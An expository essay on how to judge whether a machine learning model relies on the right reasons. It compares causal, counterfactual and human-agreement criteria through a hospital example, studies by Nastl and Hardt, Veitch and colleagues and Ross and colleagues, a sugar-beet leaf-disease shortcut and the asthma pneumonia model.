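With two hospitals, the empty set remains because severity has the same distribution at both. That set contains no features, so the algorithm returns nothing. Adding the third hospital rules out the empty set, because severity varies more there. It also rules out the symptom alone, because the best prediction from the symptom is 2/3 of its value at the first hospital but 5/6 at the third. Only the cause appears in both remaining sets, so the algorithm correctly returns it.

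The third step returns the cause without the symptom, the same result as the strict version of the causal criterion. But one of the surviving sets contains both, and it has half the error of the cause alone. The second step is therefore more useful than the third for someone who wants dependable predictions. It keeps the symptom and rejects the marker, which neither version of the causal criterion does. But this result holds only for the hospitals tested. If another hospital recorded symptoms less accurately, the set with the cause and the symptom would fail as well.

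Peters and colleagues illustrated the idea with data from experiments in which biologists disabled genes. One gene's activity varied more in these experiments than under normal conditions, so the empty set of predictors failed. But once the researchers took a second gene's activity into account, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This made the second gene a plausible cause of the first gene's activity, although nobody had supplied a mechanism.

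The method cannot identify any causes with data from only one environment, because the empty set is then trivially stable. Researchers must also know that the differences between environments don't act on the target directly. If one hospital has a new treatment that makes the disease milder, even the true causes will no longer have the same relation to severity. Nor can researchers divide their data according to the target or its effects. They couldn't treat each scanner as an environment, for example, because the disease influences the choice of scanner. The number of sets to test also grows quickly with the number of features, and 20 features give more than a million sets.

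Hidden causes are a harder problem because the main guarantee assumes that no unmeasured variable influences both the target and its causes. Peters and colleagues also describe a version that allows such variables, as long as they do not change between environments. But for a poorly understood disease, researchers may not know which variables they have failed to measure, let alone whether those variables change.

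### Sixteen prediction tasks

If causes are the right features to rely on, models that use them should hold up better in new environments. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this with tables of personal information on 16 tasks, such as predicting diabetes, unemployment, voting and deaths in hospital. Each task included environments that differed from the ones used for training.

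For each task, Nastl and Hardt chose the causal features by consulting published research, government sources and a doctor. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects the feature. A larger set of "arguably causal" features also included those that plausibly affect the target and those for which causation might run both ways. For diabetes, they classified 4 of 25 features as causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. They classified obesity and diet as only arguably causal because diabetes also affects people's weight and gives them a reason to change what they eat. They classified high blood pressure and heart disease as "anti-causal", meaning effects of the target.

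In all 16 tasks, models that used all the features were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both familiar and new environments. Their accuracy usually fell no more than the causal models' did in new environments, and in seven tasks it fell significantly less. In all five tasks with features that were effects of the target, even adding those effects to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments. Specialized methods for learning stable causal relations did no better than ordinary methods trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified any causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it.

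This is strong evidence against restricting a model to the causes that experts are sure of, but weaker evidence against using the true causes, because the sets of causal features were very small. For deaths in hospital, experts' knowledge yielded only 5 causal features out of 7,491. In seven tasks, the models with causal features did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone. The comparison therefore partly measures how much information the experts left out.

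Nastl and Hardt say that their results do not contradict the theory, which is about the worst case. If a model has all the direct causes and uses them correctly, no other model has a smaller maximum error over all possible interventions on the features. In the hospital example, the error with the cause alone is 1 no matter what happens to the symptom or the marker. But the new environments in the 16 tasks were apparently much milder than the worst case, and the available causes were incomplete.

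In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied by examining how each feature's relation to the target changed between environments. They looked at three of the tasks where the causal models had done worst by comparison. The relations that changed most included those of many features labelled causal or arguably causal, such as race and place of birth in the task of predicting income. The relations of many other features hardly changed. They concluded that either the labels were wrong or unmeasured causes were interfering, and that the earlier study had tested the theory where its assumptions failed.

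They also ran a simulation in which one feature kept its relation to the target while the relations of several others either stayed the same or reversed. The model with all the features predicted better when those relations stayed the same, but the model with only the stable feature predicted better when they reversed. Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, had found a similar pattern in a simulation of lung cancer prediction. Adding lung volume to a model with smoking and diet improved predictions for people like those in the training data, but worsened them in a simulated clinical trial, where lung volume no longer had the same correlations with smoking and diet.

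The two sides largely agree about the facts but disagree about what follows from them. Machlanski and colleagues object that Nastl and Hardt did not check whether the features were stable before calling them causal. This reply weakens the case for the causal criterion. If people accept a feature as causal only after finding that its relation to the target is stable, they are really selecting features for stability, and they could apply the same test to a symptom or a barometer reading without asking whether it is a cause.

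### When a true cause misleads

In *When Shift Happens*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues attribute the success of models that use all the features to hidden causes that affect both the features and the target and that vary between environments.

An unrecorded common cause can make a model wrong even when the model's only feature is a cause of the target. Suppose a drug helps patients recover, but doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, and nobody records how sick they are. Let recovery be *Y* = *X* − 2*U*, where *X* is the dose and *U* is the severity of the illness. At one hospital, severity is 0 and doses average 0 (on a scale where 0 is a standard dose), so recovery averages 0. At another, severity is 3 and doses average 3, so recovery averages 3 − 6 = −3. Within each hospital, a higher dose means a better recovery. But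 if doses vary little within each hospital, a model trained on the combined data will learn that higher doses go with worse recovery. The model satisfies the strict version because it uses only a cause, but it gets the direction of the effect backwards.

A feature that carries information about severity could correct this, even if it had no effect on recovery. Likewise, the barometer is useful because its reading carries information about the air pressure. Reddy and colleagues prove that adding features of this kind increases conditional informativeness, which is how much the model's inputs reveal about the target within each environment. Adding them also reduces concept shift, which is how much more someone who knew the features could learn about the target from knowing the environment.

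To see whether real data followed this pattern, Reddy and colleagues used the feature sets from Nastl and Hardt's study and moved from the causal features to larger sets. For each quantity they calculated a "sign consistency", the fraction of comparisons in which it changed in the helpful direction when accuracy improved. They report values between 0.89 and 0.94 for concept shift across five training methods, and between 0.64 and 0.89 for conditional informativeness. When extra features made a model more accurate, they usually also made the relation between its inputs and the target more stable. Under the strict version, features that aren't causes should have made it less stable.

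In the same results, XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, had an average accuracy in new environments of 69.9% with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. Nearly the whole gain came from features that experts could not confidently classify. Some of these are probably true causes, so the figures do not show that effects and other non-causes contributed much. For three of the five methods, going from the arguably causal features to all features slightly lowered accuracy in new environments.

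The evidence for hidden causes is also indirect. Reddy and colleagues infer them because several statistical relations changed at once between environments. Hidden causes would produce such changes, but so would a change in the mechanism itself. For example, US states have different rules about who can receive food stamps, so the same household might qualify in one state but not in another.

### Choosing the variables

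Before anyone can ask whether a feature causes the target, they have to choose the variables. The philosopher James Woodward calls this the problem of variable choice. Suppose one type of cholesterol, *L*, raises the risk of heart disease and another, *H*, lowers it, so that the risk is 2*L* − *H*. If someone measures only the total, *L* + *H*, the effect of raising it by 1 is undefined until they specify how it rises. The risk would go up by 2 if only *L* rose, but down by 1 if only *H* rose.

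Whether a model relies on a cause also depends partly on how people describe its features and which target they have in mind. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives two correct accounts of a broken vase that identify different causes. In one, stress from the impact exceeds the strength of the material and cracks spread through countless molecules. In the other, the cat knocked the vase off a shelf. Similarly, the features used by a model that reads X-rays could be described as single pixels, cloudy areas or damaged tissue. No pixel causes pneumonia, but damaged tissue may well cause the patient's breathlessness.

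Researchers disagree about the direction of causation in such tasks. Lange and Kording note that some machine learning papers assume that an object's category causes the data, some assume that the data cause the category, and others assume a mixture. They suggest that the relation between a concept and its properties may not be causal. If so, it is a mistake to ask whether "has wheels" is a cause or an effect of "is a bicycle", and we can't use either version of the criterion to decide whether a model should use wheels to recognize bicycles.

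Whether a feature counts as a cause also depends on how the target is defined. Nastl and Hardt classified health insurance as an effect of diabetes, because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured. But the target in their data was whether a person had been diagnosed. People with insurance may see doctors more often and so be more likely to get a diagnosis, which would make insurance a cause of the diagnosis, though not of the disease. The strict version could therefore exclude insurance when the target is the disease and allow it when the target is the diagnosis, even though the same column of data is used for both.

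Even the scanner marker could become dependable if it were defined differently. The hospitals could record whether a patient used the scanner that their hospital reserves for sicker patients, instead of which scanner it was. This would reverse the sign of *X*₃ at the new hospital, turning −*Y* + *N*₃ into *Y* − *N*₃. The three-feature model would then have an error of 1/3 at both hospitals, and the marker would be as dependable as the symptom. But defining the variable this way requires knowing how each hospital assigns its scanners.

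## Counterfactuals as the criterion

The scanner marker met the loose causal criterion. The counterfactual criterion might do better, because it concerns how a model's answers would have changed in other circumstances. People apply it in two tests that are easy to confuse. In the truth test, they imagine a different target and ask, for example, whether the model would still have diagnosed pneumonia if a patient with pneumonia had been healthy. In the input test, they imagine a different input and ask, for example, whether the diagnosis would have stayed the same if the technician had put the marker in another corner of the X-ray. The input test also requires the answer to change when something relevant changes.

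### If the truth had been different

In 1981 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a person who knows something must track the truth about it. Melchior (2021), in *Sensitivity and Inductive Knowledge Revisited*, gives the full definition. Someone knows that *p* through a method *M* if:

1. *p* is true.
2. The person believes *p* through *M*.
3. If *p* were false and the person used *M*, the person would not believe *p* through *M*.
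4. If *p* were true and the person used *M*, the person would believe *p* through *M*.

Philosophers call condition 3 sensitivity. To decide whether it holds, they look at the possible worlds most like ours in which *p* is false, where a possible world is a way things could have been.

Sensitivity is more demanding than accuracy. Suppose a disease affects 2% of patients and a model answers "healthy" for everyone. It is right 98% of the time, but it would still have answered "healthy" if one of the healthy patients had been ill.

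Sensitivity also rules out some good predictions. In Ernest Sosa's example, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his apartment building. He later believes that the bag is in the basement, and most people would say that he knows it. But if the bag had not arrived, it would have been because it snagged on the way down, and Ernie would still have believed it was in the basement. A model that forecasts an event from earlier measurements fails sensitivity in the same way whenever something can go wrong after the measurements, because its forecast would not change.

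The verdict can also depend on how far back the imagined change goes. In one of Melchior's cases, Miles has seen that a blackbird was black until yesterday and infers that it is black now. If the bird had changed colour overnight, he would still believe it was black, so on this reading his belief is insensitive. If it had been an albino all along, he would not believe it was black, so on this reading his belief is sensitive. Philosophers call the second reading "backtracking" because it allows the past to differ.

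In other cases sensitivity is too lenient. Saul Kripke changed Goldman's story of Henry and the papier-mâché barns so that the facades are always green and the real barns always red. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* explains, Henry's belief that he sees a red barn is then sensitive, but his belief that he sees a barn is not. It would be strange for him to know that it is a red barn without knowing that it is a barn.

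Sosa proposed replacing sensitivity with safety, which starts from the belief instead of the fact. A belief is safe if it is true in all nearby worlds where the person holds it. Ernie's belief is safe because bags almost never snag. Henry's belief that he sees a barn is unsafe, at least on the usual reading, because he could easily have been looking at a facade. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares Sosa's condition with Duncan Pritchard's version, which permits a few errors in nearby worlds but none in the closest. Pritchard's version is easier to apply to statistical models, which nearly always make some errors.

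Juan Comesaña devised a well-known counterexample to safety. The host of a Halloween party has asked Judy to direct guests to the house, but wants to keep a man called Michael away. If Judy sees Michael, the party will move. One guest almost wears a realistic Michael costume but chooses another, and Judy gives him the correct directions. He seems to know where the party is, yet he could easily have formed a false belief.

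A defender of safety can reply that the world with the Michael costume is not near, but then has to explain what "near" means. Timothy Williamson, who defends safety, thinks that people may have to decide whether someone has knowledge before they can decide whether the belief is safe. A doctor who uses safety to decide whether to trust a model can't make those decisions in that order.

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, nevertheless argues that people should trust a model only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and that this requires the outputs to be safe, meaning they could not easily have been wrong. In one of his examples, a model detects COVID-19 but mistakes SARS for it. Where SARS is very rare, its diagnoses can be safe. At a hospital with many SARS patients, even the correct diagnoses of the same model are unsafe, because a patient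 with COVID-19 could easily have had SARS instead and received the same diagnosis.

Safety concerns only a model's answers. Vandenburgh imagines a model that receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, and has to report *x*. The number *y* is irrelevant to the task. The model calculates *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and answers 1 if *z* is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. An explanation method could reasonably show that *y* affected the calculation, but the model is safe because its answer is right for every combination of *x* and *y*.

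### The truth test in the hospital example

In the hospital example, severity is exposure to a pollutant plus random variation, and the symptom and the marker are each severity plus noise. Suppose random variation had made a patient's disease 3 units more severe, with the same exposure. The symptom would have been 3 units higher at every hospital. The marker would have been 3 units higher at the original hospital, unchanged at a hospital that assigns scanners at random, and 3 units lower at the hospital with reversed routing.

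The table shows how much each model's prediction would have risen. All the models come from the original hospital. There, the best prediction from either the symptom or the marker alone is 2/3 of that variable's value.

| Features used | Original hospital | Random routing | Reversed routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Symptom | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Marker | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| All three | 2 | 1 | 0 |

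The model that uses only the cause is the only one in the table that satisfies the strict causal criterion, but it fails the counterfactual test at every hospital, while the model that uses the symptom passes at all of them. The cause-only model does pass if the counterfactual is read as backtracking, meaning that the patient was sicker because of more exposure.

The marker also passes the counterfactual test at the original hospital, by the same amount as the symptom, because the hospital's routing would have produced a higher marker if the patient had been sicker. It fails only if the alternatives include hospitals with other routing rules. Similarly, Clever Hans would have passed at his exhibitions because a different sum would have changed the timing of the questioner's cue.

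Vandenburgh suggests counting a possibility as nearby if it is probable enough, given the model's output. The marker's status would then depend on how likely the model is to be used on patients from a hospital with different routing, and on a threshold that someone has to choose.

### If only the input had been different

Engineers often run the input test by editing an example and seeing what happens. They might change "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review, expecting a model that rates the reviewer's opinion to give the same answer. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this expectation into a definition. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

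$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z \text{ and } z'$$

apart from cases with probability zero. *Z* is something that should not matter, such as the cuisine, and *X*(*z*) is the input that would have occurred if *Z* had been *z* and everything else had been the same.

Nobody can check this directly on collected data, because each reviewer wrote only one version of the review. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived a statistical pattern that every invariant model must show in ordinary data. The pattern depends on the direction of causation.

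When a model predicts a film's star rating from a review, the target causes the features, because the reviewer writes the text to explain the rating. If the model is invariant to genre, then among films with the same rating, its predictions must have the same distribution for every genre. This is conditional independence, written *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* | *Y*.

When a model predicts how many people will vote a product review "helpful", the features cause the target, because people read the text before they vote. Suppose the model should ignore whether the review is positive, and that a hidden common cause links positive reviews to helpful votes. For example, people who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes, and book buyers may also vote more generously. An invariant model's predictions must then have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews overall, which is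 marginal independence, *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z*. If the link instead comes from how someone selected the data, conditional independence can be the right pattern again.

These two patterns generally conflict. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of comedies and romances, and 70% of the comedies and 30% of the romances have good ratings. A model that predicts every rating correctly satisfies conditional independence, but it doesn't satisfy marginal independence because it predicts good ratings for 70% of comedies and 30% of romances. To make those percentages equal, it would have to get at least 20% of the ratings wrong.

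Veitch and colleagues trained models with a penalty for departing from either the marginal or the conditional pattern. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews to carry an irrelevant signal that was correlated with the rating. Reversing the signal changed 1.4% of the predicted labels with the conditional penalty, which matched the direction of causation, and 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. In an experiment with unaltered reviews, the mismatched penalty made a model more sensitive to irrelevant edits than no penalty did. A model that is unaffected by irrelevant edits must show the right pattern, but a model can show that pattern and still change its answer for individual reviews.

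*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) applies the theorem to data combined from several sources. It considers a target that becomes more common at one source and less common at another, while its overall frequency stays the same. A model's error does not change under this shift if, among cases with the same target, its predictions do not depend on the source. A pneumonia model with this property would gain nothing from recognizing which hospital an X-ray came from.

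But researchers must know the direction of causation to choose the pattern, and Veitch and colleagues say this has to come from knowledge of the subject. If a protein might cause a disease, or the disease might raise the protein, researchers could not tell which penalty would help and which might do harm.

### Edited reviews and contrast sets

With text, people can write the alternative input themselves. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. A Bi-LSTM, an older type of neural network for text, classified 79.3% of the original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the revised ones.

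A network trained on the revised reviews had the opposite weakness, with 89.1% accuracy on revised reviews and 62.5% on originals. Training on both gave 92.0% on revised reviews and 81.7% on originals. BERT, an early pretrained language model, lost less accuracy on the revised film reviews. But it lost more than 30 percentage points on edited examples of another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

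Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommended such edits as a standard part of testing. A contrast set is a group of examples that experts make by changing one test example slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes. For example, if a sentence correctly describes a picture of two dogs, they might change "two" to "three". A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every example right. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for 10 datasets, and performance was up to 25% lower than on the original tests. They also warned that although these sets can reveal that a model uses a wrong rule, they can't confirm that its rule is right, because nobody can write every possible edit.

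Consistency can differ sharply from accuracy. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tests misogyny detection in text that mixes Hindi and English, using pairs of messages that differ in whether the writer uses abusive language or only mentions or condemns it. A model that gives both messages in each pair the same label has an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of zero. A frontier language model matched all 416 intended labels without being given them, so current systems can draw the distinction.

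Irrelevant edits now do modest damage. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), heavy surface changes to French text lowered six language models' accuracy by 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points. Typing errors did the most harm, lowering accuracy by up to 4.02 points. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) reports that language models fail more on short, critical changes in meaning, such as a different quantifier or unit, than on long-winded rewriting. Testers need both kinds of edit, because a model that ignored every change would look perfectly stable on the irrelevant ones.

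Training on edited examples still helps. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), the best set of edits raised a model's score on edited test pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%, but raised its ordinary accuracy only from 87.2% to 88.4%. Two cruder methods of generating edits slightly lowered ordinary accuracy.

People also make bad edits. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) examined reviews that crowd workers had edited to change an opinion about food or service. In 89 of them, most human readers thought the opinion had not changed as intended. An automatic check that used two language models as judges rejected 84% of these failures. Without such a check, testers might wrongly conclude that a model had failed to respond to a change, when the edit had not made that change.

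### Features that matter without settling the answer

Researchers often call a feature spurious if they think a model should not rely on it, and *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) notes that they frequently do so without a formal definition. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) shows that the word covers two very different situations.

The name of a film's director is irrelevant to a review's sentiment. If someone replaces "Spielberg" with another name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the review is still positive. But a negation can change the correct answer. "The differential will not grow" contradicts the statement that the differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and without "not" the contradiction disappears. Many sentences contain "not" without contradicting anything, though, so a model will make mistakes if it predicts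 a contradiction whenever it finds the word or if it ignores the word.

Joshi and colleagues express the difference with two probabilities:

$$\text{PN}=P\big(Y(X_i\neq x_i)\neq y\mid X_i=x_i,\;Y=y\big)$$

$$\text{PS}=P\big(Y(X_i=x_i)=y\mid X_i\neq x_i,\;Y\neq y\big)$$

*Y*(*X*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ) is the label an example would have had if feature *i* had been *x*ᵢ. Among examples that have both the feature and the label, the probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that changing the feature would change the label. Among examples that have neither, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. Both are low for a director's name. For a negation and the label "contradiction", PN is high and PS is low.

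A tester can therefore replace the director's name and require the same answer, but can't do this with "not". To test whether a model relies on the negation alone, the tester has to keep "not" and change the rest of the example, which creates new difficulties.

Joshi and colleagues found this problem when they tested whether RoBERTa-large predicts that one sentence follows from another if they share most of their words. On examples where this rule gives the wrong answer, the model was right 56.2% of the time in one test and 93.6% in another. The harder test used constructions that were rare in the training data, such as certain passive sentences, so some of the model's errors may have had nothing to do with shared words.

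Joshi and colleagues say that knowledge of the subject is often enough to judge PN and PS. That is true of film reviews, because anyone who reads an edited review can give it a new label. But if someone edits a scan of a patient with an unexplained disease, nobody can tell from the result whether that patient would have been ill.

### Knowing what else would have changed

The truth test has the same problem. Suppose a patient has a protein level of 2 and a disease severity of 2.5. A model that predicts severity as 0.8 times the protein level would predict 1.6. What would the model have predicted if the severity had been 0?

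If the protein causes the disease, the protein level would still have been 2 and the prediction 1.6, so the model fails. If the disease causes the protein, the earlier equation *X* = 0.8*Y* + 0.6*E′* gives *E′* = 0 for this patient. The protein level and the prediction would then both have been 0, so the model passes. Both mechanisms generate the same data, so researchers can't use those data to find out whether the model passes.

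Even a well-run experiment may not be enough to answer a counterfactual question. Suppose that in a large trial, half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug might do nothing, or there might be two equally common types of patient, one that recovers only with the drug and one that recovers only without it. A patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it if the drug does nothing, but not if there are two types. The trial results would be the same in both cases.

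According to *CAFE* (2026), questions about what would have happened to an individual may have no unique answer even when researchers know the distribution of the data exactly, because they may still be uncertain about the causal diagram, the equations or the individual's unobserved circumstances. *Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) warns that guessing the wrong diagram can make the counterfactual answer wrong.

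Stronger assumptions can restore an answer. *CAFE* assumes that each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise and that researchers have measured all the variables. These assumptions rule out the story with two types of patient, because they require the drug to have the same effect on everyone. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) uses extra data instead. It proves that all causal models in the class it considers give the same counterfactual answers if they fit both the ordinary data and data from two additional environments. But scientists who adopt such assumptions are already making claims about the unknown mechanism.

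People can run some counterfactual tests while knowing much less than the true mechanism. For example, a hospital can scan a patient once on each of two scanners. Its staff can be confident that switching scanners doesn't change whether the patient has the disease, even if nobody knows what causes it. If a model's prediction changes substantially more between the two scanners than between two scans on the same machine, the model is relying on the scanner. Similarly, Pfungst could test Hans with blinders without a theory of how horses think.

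This reply helps with the negative half of the input test, where people only need to know that a change doesn't affect the target. It helps less with the truth test, because doctors can't make a patient healthy on demand while keeping everything else the same. In a study Vandenburgh describes, DeGrave and colleagues came close to doing this with images by combining healthy lungs with background features from COVID-19 patients, and the model performed worse on these images. But they could make the images only because they already knew that the evidence of the disease should be in the lungs.

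People can also be wrong about what is irrelevant. Suppose researchers train a model to ignore how patients lie on the table because they think posture is unrelated to the disease. If the disease makes lying flat painful, they have trained the model to ignore a symptom.

### Choosing the range of alternatives

Nozick returned to this subject in *Invariances* (2001), where he called a fact objective if it stays the same under all "admissible transformations". He acknowledged that this criterion is incomplete, because people must select the transformations before applying it. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) builds on Nozick's idea to argue that people should judge a statement's truth by its invariance across relevant changes, not by its probability. He quotes similar warnings from the philosophers Woodward, who says that a claim of invariance is incomplete until someone specifies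 the changes, and Federica Russo, who says that social scientists have no "golden recipe" for choosing environments.

Nozick answered that scientists discover the admissible transformations and the objective facts together, and use each to correct the other. Physicists once regarded an object's length as the same for every observer. Special relativity showed that length depends on the observer's motion, while a particular combination of distance and time does not. This changed both which transformations counted as admissible and which quantities counted as objective. But such corrections can take generations, and a hospital that wants to use a model next month has to choose a range of alternatives now.

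The choice can determine the verdict on every feature in the hospital example, not only the marker. Lopez-Paz discusses an example with the same structure, in which variances differ between environments. When exposure and the random part of severity both have a variance of 1, as at the original hospital, the best prediction from exposure and the symptom gives each a weight of 1/2. When both variances are 4, the best weights are 1/5 for exposure and 4/5 for the symptom. Only a model that uses exposure alone can keep the same weight in both cases, and a new treatment could make even that model fail.

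So before running either test, people have to specify where they will use the model and what might differ there. A hospital can list scanners, routing rules and types of patient without knowing what causes the disease, but the list may leave out a difference nobody has thought to record.

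## Agreement with human judgement as the criterion

The human agreement criterion counts a model's reasons as right if people who know the subject would accept them. It relies directly on human judgement, which hospital staff also use when they choose which scanners, routing rules and patients to include in a test. *Usefulness of interpretability methods to explain deep learning based plant stress phenotyping* (2020) applies the criterion to plant disease. The paper takes a model to be right for the correct reasons if it relies on visual features that make physiological sense, as a plant pathologist does when explaining a diagnosis by pointing out signs on a leaf.

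In the hospital example, this criterion gives a better result than either version of the causal one. Doctors would accept both the exposure and the symptom because they understand how each is connected to the disease. They would reject the marker if they knew that it only reflects how the hospital assigns its scanners. The model they approved would have an error of 1/2 at all three hospitals.

People can express such judgements in several ways:

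- They can mark the parts of an input that a model should or should not use, for example by outlining the leaf in a photograph.
- They can write a rationale, a short explanation of why an answer is correct.
- They can supply concepts that the model should use on the way to its answer, as Andolfi and Giunchiglia did with their labelled image of each digit.
- They can grade the steps of a model's written reasoning.

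### A penalty for the wrong reasons

Ross and colleagues built people's marks into training. Their loss has three terms:

$$L=L_{\text{answers}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{reasons}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{size}}$$

$$L_{\text{answers}}=-\sum_n\log q_n(c_n),\qquad L_{\text{reasons}}=\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log q_n(k)\Big)^2,\qquad L_{\text{size}}=\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term is small when the model gives a high probability to the correct answers. Here *q*<sub>n</sub>(*k*) is the probability the model gives to class *k* on example *n*, and *c*<sub>n</sub> is the correct class for that example.

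The second term contains the human judgement. *A*<sub>nd</sub> is 1 if someone has marked feature *d* of example *n* as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise, so unmarked features add nothing. The derivative measures how much the model's log probabilities would change if that feature's value, *x*<sub>nd</sub>, changed slightly, and squaring it makes increases and decreases count equally. The third term is standard and keeps the model's parameters, *θ*, small. The constants *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ weight the second and third terms, and Ross and colleagues recommend choosing *λ*₁ so that the first two terms are of similar size.

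Suppose a simple model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score *z*, and gives the disease a probability of *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). For a feature with weight *w*, the derivative in the second term is *w*(1 − 2*p*). If *p* is 0.9 and the scanner marker has a weight of 2, the derivative is 2 × (1 − 1.8) = −1.6, and the penalty is *λ*₁ × (−1.6)² = 2.56*λ*₁. Lowering the marker's weight to 0 removes the penalty.

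Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding the use of relevant features instead, because even a relevant feature should often have little effect on the answer in a clear-cut case, and nobody knows in advance how large the effect should be. They also chose not to delete the marked features, because people's marks can be imprecise. When they marked the gray squares in their digit images, the network did as well on the test as one trained on unaltered digits.

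Another of their experiments used tiny colour images that a network could classify by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three pixels at the top middle all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Networks trained only on labels consistently learned the corner rule, but they learned the other rule when the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant. Both rules fitted the data, so the researchers were choosing between them rather than correcting a mistake. People who preferred the corner rule could have made the opposite choice.

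### Leaves on a gel

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of this penalty to detecting Cercospora leaf spot, a disease of sugar beet. The team imaged discs cut from healthy and infected leaves, each lying on agar, a nutrient gel. The camera recorded many wavelengths, including some that people cannot see. A neural network distinguished infected from healthy discs with 99% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. The team found this suspicious because the task is difficult and only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

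Heat maps showed that the network focused on the gel when it identified infected discs, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The gel under infected leaves reflected light differently from the gel under healthy ones. A plant biologist judged that the background was always a wrong reason, so the team retrained the network with a penalty for using it. The retrained network focused on the leaf, and often on the spots.

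Its accuracy fell to 95%, but the test images still contained the gel that had helped the first network. The team had no images without this clue, so they replaced the background in the test images with a uniform filling:

| Background in the test images | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Original gel | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the backgrounds in the training images | 81% | 87% |
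| Average of the whole training images | 50% | 82% |

Guessing would give 50%. The correction worked less well on ordinary colour images, where the team could not make another network ignore the background completely at any penalty strength.

The biologist did not need to know how to recognize an early infection. Schramowski and colleagues note that even experts can't be certain what a valid explanation looks like at that stage, and suggest that removing wrong reasons may then be better than prescribing right ones. The corrected network could still classify leaves without visible symptoms, but for those leaves the biologist could confirm only that the network was using the leaf, not that it had found a sign of the disease.

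### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

The same team also tested how explanations affect trust. They told 106 people a simple rule for classifying small black-and-white images and showed them the answers of an AI whose accuracy rose to 100%. People who saw only the answers trusted the AI more as it improved, and so did people who also saw dots on the pixels that the rule depends on. When the dots settled on the wrong pixels, trust did not rise significantly. But the researchers had simulated the AI's learning, so the participants were judging dots that no real model had computed.

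Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, and contrast it with faithfulness. An explanation can have one without the other. For instance, engineers can train a second program to explain the first program's answer by imitating explanations that people write. Readers may find these explanations convincing, but nothing guarantees that they describe how the first program reached its answer.

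Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation isn't necessarily faithful just because it helps people make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model works.

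People who apply the agreement criterion must therefore first find out what the model relies on by testing it, for example by erasing the words that an explanation marks as most important and seeing whether the answer changes. Only then can they judge whether that reliance is acceptable. If they skip the testing, they may approve a model whose real reasons they would have rejected. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation.

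### What doctors knew about asthma

People are worth consulting because they know things that are not in the data. A good example is the model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, whose history Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) give in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The model predicted death from pneumonia, although Ross and colleagues later reported that it predicted readmission to hospital.

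In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. (The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.) But a less accurate method, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. This pattern arose because patients with asthma received better care, usually immediate admission to intensive care.

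The researchers knew how to correct the way a neural network handled asthma. They still decided not to use the networks on patients, because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, a network might have recommended not admitting them.

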